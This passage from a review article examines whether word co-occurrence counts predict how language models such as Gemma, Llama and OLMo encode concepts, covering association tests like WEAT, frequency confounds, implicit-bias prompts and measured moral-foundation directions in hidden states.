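The theory also assumes that every combination of values has its own word, so the word determines the value of every variable. In simulations that met this assumption, with three to seven variables and random dependencies among them, the differences for a given variable had average cosines between 0.97 and nearly 1. The researchers then tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Differences for the same concept pointed in partly similar directions, though with lower cosines than in the simulations, and those for different concepts were almost at right angles.

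This supports the read-out claim more strongly than it supports the geometry claim. The theory gives a reason why a direction for a concept should exist. But nobody can observe the hidden variables, so we can't use the theory to predict the angle between care and loyalty from word counts.

### Months, states and animals in Gemma

Direct comparisons with language models can test the geometry claim without a proof. Karkada and colleagues used 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia to predict the shapes that months and years would form, then compared these with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt was "The month of the year is" or "In the year", followed by the month or year. The hidden states formed the same shapes as the word vectors, a ring for months and an open curve for years. For the US states, the main components again varied slowly across the map, both in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma,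 a smaller model that turns passages into vectors.

The evidence for these matches is a set of plots, which do not measure how much of the model's geometry the counts explain. Some of that geometry is also unrelated to meaning. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states. For US states, the strongest component separated names that Gemma splits into two pieces, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left that component out. Spelling could affect moral words too. "Unjust", "unfair" and "unkind" share a prefix, and a model that splits it off may place these words together partly for that reason.

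Nava and Wyart repeated their test of word hierarchies on the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, and scored the match. It was again better than with shuffled labels. In a stricter control, they kept the same 15 words in each tree and shuffled only their positions. The real arrangement still matched better, so choosing 15 related words does not by itself explain the match.

The match was "much weaker" for hidden states in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, although still better than chance. One interpretation is that counts mainly determine the parts of a model that most resemble word2vec, such as the output vectors, since each word has only one. But the crude test of the middle layers could also explain the weaker match, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers input a single capitalized word, such as "Animal", without a surrounding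 sentence, and did not try to find the best layer.

Nava and Wyart also found that co-occurrence counts can produce a pattern that other researchers had explained by its usefulness. Kiho Park and colleagues had reported that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. They argued that this would allow a change from bird to fish without affecting whether the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in artificial vectors they built using only the average rate at which co-occurrence falls with distance in the hierarchy. A neat arrangement of moral concepts could likewise come from word statistics, so it would not by itself be evidence of a special mechanism for moral reasoning.

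### What word vectors leave out

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 base models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They found that the models broadly agree on how concepts relate to one another and on how context changes them. They report that the agreement on concepts "cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics" and that it collapses when they scramble the context.

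Shuffling a sentence changes the word order but leaves most words near the same neighbours. If hidden states depended only on those neighbours, the models should still agree after the shuffle. Their lower agreement is good evidence that hidden states depend on more than neighbouring words. It is weaker evidence against predicting geometry from pair counts, because scrambled sentences are unlike the ordinary text the models were trained on. Pair counts in the training text might still predict the broad arrangement of concepts in normal sentences, with word order adding detail.

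Other results from the same study fit this interpretation. Hu and colleagues placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by [word]". They measured how far each word's hidden state moved from its neutral position. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in four models. Word vectors therefore contain a little information even about the effect of context. But no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in how the hidden states moved.

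Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, looked for the missing information in models' behavior. They gave eight assistant models word-association tests on 5,000 nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. In one test, the model was given a cue and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. In another, it came up with five associations of its own. Two cues counted as similar if they led to similar responses.

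Word similarities from the multiple-choice test matched those among hidden states much better than similarities from free association did. The researchers attribute this to the design of the tests, since free responses range over so many words that two cues rarely share any. Adding the multiple-choice answers to other models' hidden states and FastText, a program similar to word2vec, also improved predictions of hidden-state similarities for new words.

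This suggests that a model's geometry contains information that ordinary word vectors lack, and that some of it is related to the model's choices. But FastText was trained on a different corpus, so it may have missed some of that information because of the text rather than because of the limits of counting words. A fairer comparison would count words in the language model's own training text.

### How often a pair has to appear

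Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted words in the models' own training text. They studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. Such a relation is linear if multiplying the hidden state for any musician by the same matrix and adding the same constant gives the hidden state from which the model predicts the instrument. The same calculation should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar.

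The researchers fitted a formula to eight examples of each relation. They then used it to edit hidden states, for instance to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, and recorded how often the edit worked. They treated a success rate above 90% as nearly perfect linearity. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) for about 10,000 names and terms. They counted two terms as co-occurring if both appeared in the same training sequence, a much longer window than word2vec uses.

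The success rate correlated more strongly with how often subject and object co-occurred (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Relations became reliably linear once their subjects and objects co-occurred, on average, about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, which has 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about 2,000 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion, and about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B. Each OLMo model's threshold was the same at every stage of training that the researchers checked, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. The threshold may fall as models get larger, but three models are too few to be sure.

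A model can also answer correctly without representing the relation linearly. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time.

These thresholds come from a correlation, since nobody changed the counts and retrained the models. They also apply to averages over a relation, and the correlation may be weaker for individual pairs. When Merullo and colleagues used the geometry to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text, they were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates for subject–object pairs were barely better than guessing the average.

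The study covers only factual relations. The researchers left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, because it is harder to decide what to count. Moral claims have the same difficulty because "Theft is" has many reasonable completions, while "The capital of France is" has only one correct completion, "Paris". If similar thresholds applied to moral claims, a pair such as "murder" and "wrong" would easily pass them in a corpus of trillions of words. Low counts would mostly affect rare terms such as "simony", the sale of church offices.

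### Negation, roles and ambiguous words

More text does not help when sentences with different meanings produce the same counts. "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is not wrong" each add one to the count for the pair "stealing" and "wrong", so this count would stay the same if every author in a corpus switched from the first sentence to the second. The counts for "not" would change, but "not" appears near almost everything, and a table of pairs does not record what "not" negates.

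Next-word prediction treats "Stealing is" and "Stealing is not" as separate contexts, so a model can learn different hidden states for them. Under Zhao and colleagues' theory, the difference between these states can still shrink. If the same set of words follows both phrases in the training text, including "wrong" and "acceptable", the hidden states converge on the same direction and only L_in makes the predictions differ.

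Sentences that differ only in who did what to whom are a clearer case. If "The guard beat the prisoner" is followed by "The one who needed a doctor was the", the likely next word is "prisoner". If the prisoner beat the guard, it is "guard". A model that predicts well must distinguish the two sentences, although their pair counts are the same. The comparisons with Gemma do not test this, because each used single words, either alone or in a fixed phrase.

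Ambiguous words show most directly how context can change the geometry. In Gemma, "May" joins the ring of months only if the prompt makes its meaning clear. When Karkada and colleagues gave the model the names of the months with no other text, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. They have no theory of how the model uses context to correct this. A researcher could count each sense of a word separately, but would first have to label every occurrence, perhaps with a language model, so the forecast would no longer depend on counting alone.

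### Why moral words are harder than months

Months suit a theory based on counts unusually well because they have an agreed order, so a researcher can assign April the number 4 before looking at any text. Moral words have no agreed coordinates. A researcher has to take them from a psychological map such as Schwartz's, which may be wrong, or estimate them from the counts, which would make a good fit less impressive.

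Month names also appear near similar words in most kinds of writing, because writers everywhere use the same calendar. This is partly why Wikipedia counts could predict the ring in Gemma, which learned from a much larger body of text. But writers disagree about fairness. Some call a tax fair if everyone pays the same rate, while others call it fair if the rich pay a higher rate. Both uses add to the same row of the table, so the row is an average that depends on which writers the corpus includes and might not describe either group.

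Moral words are mostly abstract, and Hu and colleagues found that abstract words respond less predictably to context. In four models, more concrete words tended to follow the average direction of movement between prompts more closely, with correlations between concreteness and departure from that direction ranging from −0.21 to −0.41. But counts can still predict how a model encodes some abstract words. Nava and Wyart's predictions also matched Gemma's output vectors for trees that start from "cognition", though these trees contain only words with a clear place in a hierarchy.

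A short prompt is enough to place "May" among the months, but the judgement a moral word expresses can depend on the rest of the text, even when the word's sense is clear. "Loyal" has the same sense in "loyal to her friends" and "loyal to the cartel", but many readers would consider only one of these a virtue. Whether a killing was murder may depend on something several pages earlier. A forecast that gives "loyal" a single position can only describe an average over such cases.

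## Association tests: measuring value-laden links between words

An association test measures whether one set of words lies closer than another to a set of attribute words. This is useful because many questions about values do not require a word's exact position. For example, to find out whether a corpus presents loyalty as good, it may be enough to check whether "loyal" lies closer to pleasant words than "treacherous" does. Researchers can calculate much the same score from word counts as from word vectors, so they can also use these tests to check the geometry claim one contrast at a time.

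### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known association test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology. In the IAT, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. If they sort "tulip" faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when flowers share a key with unpleasant words, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replacing reaction times with cosines between word vectors.

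WEAT uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. The score of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

If A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size is

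d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

Suppose that "loyal" scores 0.15 and "honest" 0.25, while "treacherous" scores −0.20 and "deceitful" −0.10. The test statistic is 0.40 − (−0.30) = 0.70. The two means are 0.20 and −0.15, and the sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.21, so the effect size is 0.35/0.21, or about 1.67. (The population standard deviation, which some researchers use instead, gives 1.92. With that version the largest possible effect size is 2.)

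A permutation test estimates how likely such a result would be by chance. It divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and finds the fraction of divisions whose test statistic is at least as large as the original. Four words can be divided in six ways, and only the original division reaches 0.70, so p = 1/6. This is the smallest p-value possible with four target words, however strong the association. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 divisions, and p can fall below 0.0001.

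If we divide all four scores by ten, the effect size is still 1.67 and p is still 1/6. Both numbers describe how cleanly the two lists separate, regardless of how far apart they are. The effect size can therefore be near its maximum even when the differences in cosine are too small to matter for anything else.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to vectors from GloVe, a program similar to word2vec, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Pleasant words were closer to flowers than to insects, and closer to European-American names than to African-American names. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. People who took the corresponding Implicit Association Test (IAT) had an effect size of 0.72. This difference doesn't mean that the vectors are more biased than people, because the IAT measures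 variation among people, whereas WEAT measures variation among words.

They also scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. These scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Word2vec vectors trained on news articles gave similar results on all the tests, so the associations do not depend on one program or one corpus.

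This is strong evidence for the read-out claim, at least for valence and gender. Caliskan and colleagues did not compare the scores with word counts, but they mention pilot work on free association, a related task, in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results than word vectors.

### Calculating the score from counts

The theory of word vectors shows how a WEAT score depends on counts. If the vectors keep all their dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two words' vectors is their entry in M*. A word's score, computed with dot products instead of cosines, is then its average entry with the words in A minus its average entry with the words in B. Where those entries are close to PMI, the score is roughly the word's average PMI with the words in A minus its average PMI with the words in B.

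In the invented four-word language, "kind" has an entry of 0.4 with "fair" and −0.8 with "unjust". If A contains only "fair" and B contains only "unjust", "kind" scores 1.2 and "cruel" scores −1.2. The corresponding difference in PMI for "kind" is log 1.5 − log 3/7, or 1.25. The overall frequency of "kind" cancels out of this difference, leaving log 3.5, which means that a neighbour of "fair" is 3.5 times as likely to be "kind" as a neighbour of "unjust" is.

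A WEAT score depends on only a small part of the geometry. When opposites often co-occur in that language, "kind" lies closer to "cruel" than to "fair". But its cosine with "fair" (0.10) is still higher than its cosine with "unjust" (−0.38), so its score, now calculated with cosines, is 0.48. The score was 1 when opposites co-occurred only as often as expected by chance. WEAT can therefore distinguish praise from blame even when the virtues do not cluster together, so a high score is not evidence that they do.

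Researchers can also skip the vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define the association of a word c with list A rather than list B as

PMI(A, c) − PMI(B, c) = log [P(c | A) / P(c | B)]

Here P(c | A) is the probability that a word near any member of A is c. On Wikipedia, "nurse" scores 1.32 for female against male words, so it is 3.7 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones.

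This score also has a standard error of approximately √(1/f_A + 1/f_B), where f_A and f_B are the numbers of times c appears near each list. Suppose "loyalty" appears 40 times near pleasant words and 10 times near unpleasant ones, and the two lists have equally many neighbours overall. The word is then 4 times as likely to appear near the pleasant words, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 8. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 3.2 and 5. More text does not make a permutation test more precise in this way, because its precision depends on the number of words in the lists.

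Valentini and colleagues used the same Wikipedia text to compare PMI, which counts direct neighbours, with trained word vectors. The correlation between the gender scores and the share of women in each occupation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe. For the share of women among people with a given first name, it was 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the other two. Counting direct neighbours was therefore about as informative as training vectors. Most occupations had a statistically significant association with one gender under the PMI method, but only two did under the permutation test on word2vec.

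The two methods could correlate similarly with employment figures yet score individual words differently. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested this more directly. They measured the gender of a word by the dot product of its vector with a direction running from a female word to its male counterpart, and averaged over ten pairs such as "she" and "he". They proved that if the vectors reproduced the table of counts exactly, this measure would be a multiple of log [P(w | he) / P(w | she)]. This let them compare the value expected from Wikipedia counts with the value measured in word2vec vectors trained on the same text.

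| Type of word | Average strength expected from counts | Average strength in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly chosen words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |

Direct counts predicted the average strength for ordinary words but badly underestimated it for words with a strong link to gender. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the counts to −1.047 in the vectors, where negative means female. A word's direction could also change, as with "architect", which went from slightly female in the counts (−0.063) to male in the vectors (0.162).

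Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect links, which arise when two words share many neighbours. According to Valentini and colleagues, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) also found that indirect links contribute substantially to WEAT scores. The paper mainly traces those scores to their sources in the training text.

Moral words may behave the same way. "Murder" shares neighbours with "crime", "victim" and "brutal", so its vector may be more negative than its direct co-occurrence with "bad" and "good" would suggest. This is a reason to forecast from the leading eigenvectors of the whole table, which include indirect links, instead of looking up a few word pairs.

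### How word lists and frequency distort the score

WEAT results can depend heavily on which words the researcher chooses. If each of the four lists contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because two scores always lie one population standard deviation either side of their mean. Using one-word lists, Ethayarajh and colleagues got "door" to test as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". In another test, the scores for "dog" and "cat" differed by just 0.001, yet the effect size was still 2. Longer lists make such extreme results harder to produce, but the researcher must still choose which words represent goodness.

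Frequency causes a different problem, because the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and a cosine divides by that length. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 2 with both "good" and "evil", meaning the counts associate it equally with each. If the vector for "door" has length 2 and those for "good" and "evil" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, so "door" appears slightly good. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, with one attribute word on each side, a word with no preference in the counts is guaranteed to score zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. They point out that "man" and "woman" nearly meet this condition, but that lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

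Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, showed that the distortion can be large. In word2vec and GloVe vectors, very common words tended to be closer to male words than to female ones. To test whether this reflected how people write, they randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys every real association. They trained new vectors on five shuffled copies, and the common words were still closer to male words, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

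The likely cause is that the male attribute words are more common than the female ones. "He" appears 11.8 million times in that copy of Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. The PMI score had no clear relationship with frequency, although it leaned slightly male for all words.

Word frequency could distort association scores for moral words if the virtue words on a list are much more common than the vice words. Words that appear often in the corpus might then seem to be linked to virtue just because they are frequent. Running the test on shuffled text would show how large a score frequency alone can produce. A forecast from counts could also match WEAT scores partly because both reflect frequency, so a good match would need the same check.

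### Tests of right and wrong

Being pleasant is different from being morally good. Keeping a promise, for example, can be good but unpleasant. Several researchers have therefore built association tests specifically for moral judgement.

Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues introduced one of these, the Moral Choice Machine, in 2019. It uses a sentence encoder, a program that converts a sentence into one vector. For a question such as "Should I kill people?", the score is the question's cosine similarity to an answer meaning yes minus its cosine similarity to an answer meaning no. An action's overall score is the average over ten phrasings of the question.

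Using whole sentences helps when a verb's meaning depends on its object. The method rates killing people as wrong and killing time as acceptable, whereas "kill" has the same word vector in both phrases. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) compared two sentence encoders on verbs that a WEAT-style score had ranked as most positive or most negative. The moral score's correlation with the WEAT score was 0.73 for the older encoder and 0.88 for the newer one, which builds on the language model BERT.

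These correlations are weaker evidence of a link between counts and moral judgement than they appear. Schramowski and colleagues tested only verbs from the two ends of the scale, which usually produces a higher correlation than testing the full range. Many of the positive verbs were about celebration, travel or affection, and the negative ones ranged from "misdeal" to "murder", so a method that measured only pleasantness could do well on this list. The older encoder's training also included some supervised learning, so its scores do not come from plain text alone.

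*Moral association graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) starts from people's word associations instead of text. The associations come from the Small World of Words, in which about 100 people responded to each of more than 12,000 English cue words with the first words that came to mind. The moral relevance of a cue is the proportion of its responses that appear in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of about 1,700 words related to the five foundations. If 30 of 100 responses to "cigarette" were words such as "bad" or "disgusting", its score would be 0.3. The score measures how much people moralize something, not whether they approve of it.

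Ramezani and Xu compared these scores with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about issues such as abortion. In English, Dutch and Spanish, the human associations matched the survey better than word2vec, BERT and GPT-3.5 did, though not always better than GPT-4. Ramezani and Xu also scored English words separately for each foundation and compared the results with annotations of news articles. For care, the correlation with the annotations was almost the same for the human associations (0.29) and word2vec (0.28). For loyalty, it was 0.21 for the human associations but −0.12 for word2vec, so words that word2vec placed closer to loyalty were, on average, slightly less likely to appear in passages about loyalty.

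Word vectors did better on whole texts. When Ramezani and Xu averaged word scores to judge whether Reddit posts were about morality, the word2vec scores correlated at 0.52 with human labels, compared with 0.48 for word associations. The two were nearly equal on tweets and on short statements of social rules. Rough word scores may be good enough in a text with many words, because some of the errors cancel out.

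In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues later estimated the word associations people in earlier periods would have given. They describe co-occurrence statistics as "inherently noisy predictors of conceptual relations", so they combined them with vectors from BERT. They trained a neural network on modern word associations and applied it to American texts going back to the 1850s. For modern words left out of training, its estimates of moral relevance correlated with human scores at 0.67.

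Ramezani and colleagues then compared these estimates with the proportion of each word's nearest neighbours in the text that were moral words. The correlation was 0.53 across all words and decades, but 0.08 for 22 diseases and 0.04 for political leaders, neither of which was statistically significant. Cholera could therefore be a morally charged topic in a decade when its name was not especially likely to appear beside moral words.

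This comparison is a limited test of counting. The estimates come from the neural network, which also received the co-occurrence counts as input, so part of the overall correlation is built in. The count includes only words next to each other and leaves out indirect links. Diseases as a group also had high moral relevance, and a correlation is harder to detect within a group whose members are alike. The results suggest that direct co-occurrence with moral words is a poor guide to differences within a topic, but they do not show how well the leading eigenvectors of a full table would do.

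The same study measured valence as the average sentiment of the sentences containing a word. Across about 20,000 concepts, valence had a correlation of 0.45 with moral polarity (whether people link the word to moral praise or blame) and −0.14 with moral relevance. A forecast based only on valence would therefore predict praise and blame moderately well but would be poor at predicting which topics people moralize.

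### From word vectors to hidden states

WEAT needs one vector per word. To use it on hidden states, researchers commonly put each word into a bland sentence, such as "This is loyalty". A researcher who tries many combinations of sentence, layer and position may find one with a large effect size by chance.

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) measures associations using the model's predictions instead of its hidden states. With a model such as BERT, which fills in blanks, a researcher can compare the probability of "he" in "___ likes algebra" with its probability when "algebra" is also blank. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. This has the same form as PMI, with the model's predictions in place of corpus counts, so the score for a pair of words is easy to compare with their PMI in a corpus.

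Tests that use hidden states have a further problem because, in many language models, a few components are large for almost every text, which keeps hidden states within a narrow range of directions. Suppose the component that all four words share in the four-word language rises from 0.447 to 10. The cosine between "kind" and "fair" is then 0.992, and between "kind" and "unjust" it is 0.980. The score for "kind" falls from 1 to 0.012, even though the differences among the four words are unchanged.

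This does not show up in the effect size, because all the scores shrink by the same factor. In a real model, the shared component also varies slightly between texts, with punctuation or word frequency for example, and this variation can be larger than the remaining differences in meaning. Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting the average hidden state of many texts before calculating cosines. The concept directions that Yu and colleagues computed largely avoid it, because subtracting one average from another cancels whatever the two sets of scenarios share.

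### Prompted association tests

Companies often do not give outsiders access to a model's hidden states, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They described it in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which they published in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as seven about weddings and family and seven about offices and careers. The model has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word.

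The score is the proportion of family words the model assigns to Julia plus the proportion of career words it assigns to Ben, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is about 0 for a model with no preference. If the model assigns three of the seven family words to Julia and six of the seven career words to Ben, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

Bai and colleagues tested eight assistant models, including GPT-4, on 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 showed almost no bias when asked directly, but when asked to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, a bias score of 1. Averaged over the models, the responses showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to have higher scores. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found a similar contrast in seven models, in both English and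 Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

A score of 1 means that the association is consistent, but not necessarily strong. The model has to choose a name every time, so a slight but consistent preference can produce the same answers as an overwhelming one. The effect size in WEAT also measures consistency. The answers reflect post-training as well as the corpus. According to Bai and colleagues, the scores correlate with association tests on embeddings and predict biased decisions better than those tests do.

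Test results can change when a model reasons, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning, 50 times in each condition.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
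| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The change for Claude is the clearest evidence that reasoning can lower the score, because the researchers used the same model and only switched reasoning on. The OpenAI comparison involves two models, so other differences between them could also have contributed. The change was not statistically significant for Gemini or Llama.

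Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause" often comes before words such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" often comes before "peace" and "health". People rate both words as neutral when asked, but on indirect tests they associate "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones. These words are a good test of the effect of co-occurrence because their valence seems to come almost entirely from their neighbours. Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations for these words, although it had done so for social stereotypes.

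A likely explanation is that post-training taught some of the models to avoid stereotypes, and that reasoning gives them more opportunity to recognize one. If reasoning weakened every association learned from word statistics, both kinds should have declined. The same model, with the same corpus and trained parameters, can therefore get very different scores depending on its settings. Word counts could at most predict the score before post-training and reasoning correct for stereotypes.

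### Moral associations in people and in Llama

A model can also take the free-association test that produced the Small World of Words. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, the same 12,000 cues and instructions as the human participants. They presented each cue 100 times and asked for up to three responses each time. For moral cues, Llama's most common response was almost always one that people had also given. People had also given just under 80% of its ten most common responses. The nearest neighbours in word2vec matched the human responses noticeably less well.

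Xiang and colleagues scored words on each foundation using two networks, one built from the human responses and one from Llama's, with each cue linked to its responses. They gave 626 words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary a starting value of 1 for a virtue or −1 for a vice, then let these values spread along the links. A word could therefore acquire a moral value through intermediate words. For example, "birth" connects "mother" and "life".

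The researchers compared the resulting values with the annotations of news articles that Ramezani and Xu had used. The correlations were similar for the two networks:

| Foundation | Human associations | Llama associations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Llama matched the annotations slightly better than people did on four of the five foundations. The annotations record which words appear in news passages about each foundation, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text has an advantage at predicting such a measure. Llama's closer match therefore does not mean that it understands the foundations better than people do.

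The human and Llama networks were most similar in their positive words. Words such as "church", "religion" and "priest" ranked near the top in both. The most negative words in the human network included "disgusting", "vomit" and "traitor", while those in Llama's included "betrayal", "prejudice" and "discrimination". For the 50 most negative words in each foundation, people gave proportionally more emotional responses and more concrete ones than Llama did. For fairness, 24% of human responses were concrete, compared with 12% of Llama's.

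Xiang and colleagues attribute these differences to people's physical and emotional experience, which a model trained on text lacks. Post-training could also be responsible. "Abortion", "immigrant" and "homosexual" scored more positively in Llama's network than in the human network, as we might expect if developers had trained the model to avoid offence. Repeating the test on the base model would help separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training.

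The responses to "kind" that set the human network apart included "type" and "sort", while those that set Llama's apart included "nurturing", "charitable" and "warmth". People were thinking of both senses of the word, but Llama leaned towards the moral one. Corpus counts also mix the two senses, so a forecast based on them might match people's associations with "kind" better than it matches Llama's.

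## Moral and value directions measured inside language models

An association test covers one contrast at a time. To test a whole map of morality, researchers need a direction in the hidden states for each foundation or value, so they can compare the directions. Several groups have measured such directions, and a forecast from word counts would have to match their results.

### Five foundations in fourteen models

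Yu and colleagues studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and the assistant version of each. They took a published set of one-sentence scenarios, each describing a violation of one moral foundation, and used another language model to expand it to more than 200 per foundation. They found each foundation's direction by contrasting its scenarios with the same 216 scenarios about breaches of mere convention.

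They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. For each direction, they measured the gap between the scores of posts about that foundation and the scores of posts with no moral content. They expressed this gap in units of the typical spread within each set. In the base models, the gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the largest median gap (0.39) and loyalty the smallest (0.24).

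These effects are small. In a typical base model, a randomly chosen authority post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the layer with the largest gap and used the same posts to choose it. They also considered only layers where the gap had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones at a third of layers on average.

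A single direction for moral content in general could pass this test for all five foundations, so passing it doesn't show that the foundations are separate. Directions that contrast one foundation with another give better evidence. Using these, Yu and colleagues found that sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14, with gaps between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.

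Moral Foundations Theory would instead group fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. Surveys also disagree about the grouping, so the mismatch does not show that the models misrepresent people. But the models' clustering of fairness, loyalty and authority fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions". The separation of care and sanctity from that cluster counts against reducing all of morality to harm, but it does not support five distinct dimensions.

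A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model might barely distinguish loyalty from authority, or a direction computed from tidy one-sentence scenarios might transfer badly to Reddit posts. Training a probe on the posts would help separate these explanations.

To find out what makes up each direction, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a hidden state into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They took the ten features closest to each direction and had a language model describe the web passages that activated them most. In various models, features near the care direction responded to early childhood development and safety policy, while features near the authority direction responded to national leaders and the founding of institutions. Two features near the sanctity direction responded to Christian education for children.

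Many of these are topics, not moral judgements. That is encouraging for a forecast from word counts, because word counts should separate topics well. It also suggests that a "care" direction might respond to a neutral report about a nursery.

### What six moral probes have in common

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the angles between the directions for six moral foundations, including liberty, in three base models from the OLMo family. For each foundation, a language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one moral and one neutral sentence, matched for topic, length and grammar. A probe trained on 32 of the pairs learned one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and these weights are the foundation's direction.

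The probes distinguished moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly, although each test used only 16 sentences. The angles between the six directions are more informative. Their cosines would be close to 1 if a model encoded only that a text was about morality, and close to 0 if it encoded the foundations as unrelated. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75°.

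That number means little without a comparison, so the study trained two more sets of probes on six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic.

| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | A matched one for each moral sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | A matched one for each sentence | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One shared set of 40 | 0.53 |

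The last row shows how easily the method can create similarity. When every probe has to separate its concept from the same 40 sentences, each direction partly points away from those sentences. Matched sentences remove this effect, and the moral directions still share something that the non-moral ones lack.

However, the non-moral concepts are a weak baseline because concepts such as tense and formality have no obvious connection to each other, whereas the six foundations are all moral concepts. A fairer baseline would be a set of related concepts, such as six kinds of illness or six sports, which might also share a component.

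The shared component appears early in training. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement on 37 saved versions of the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Training step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

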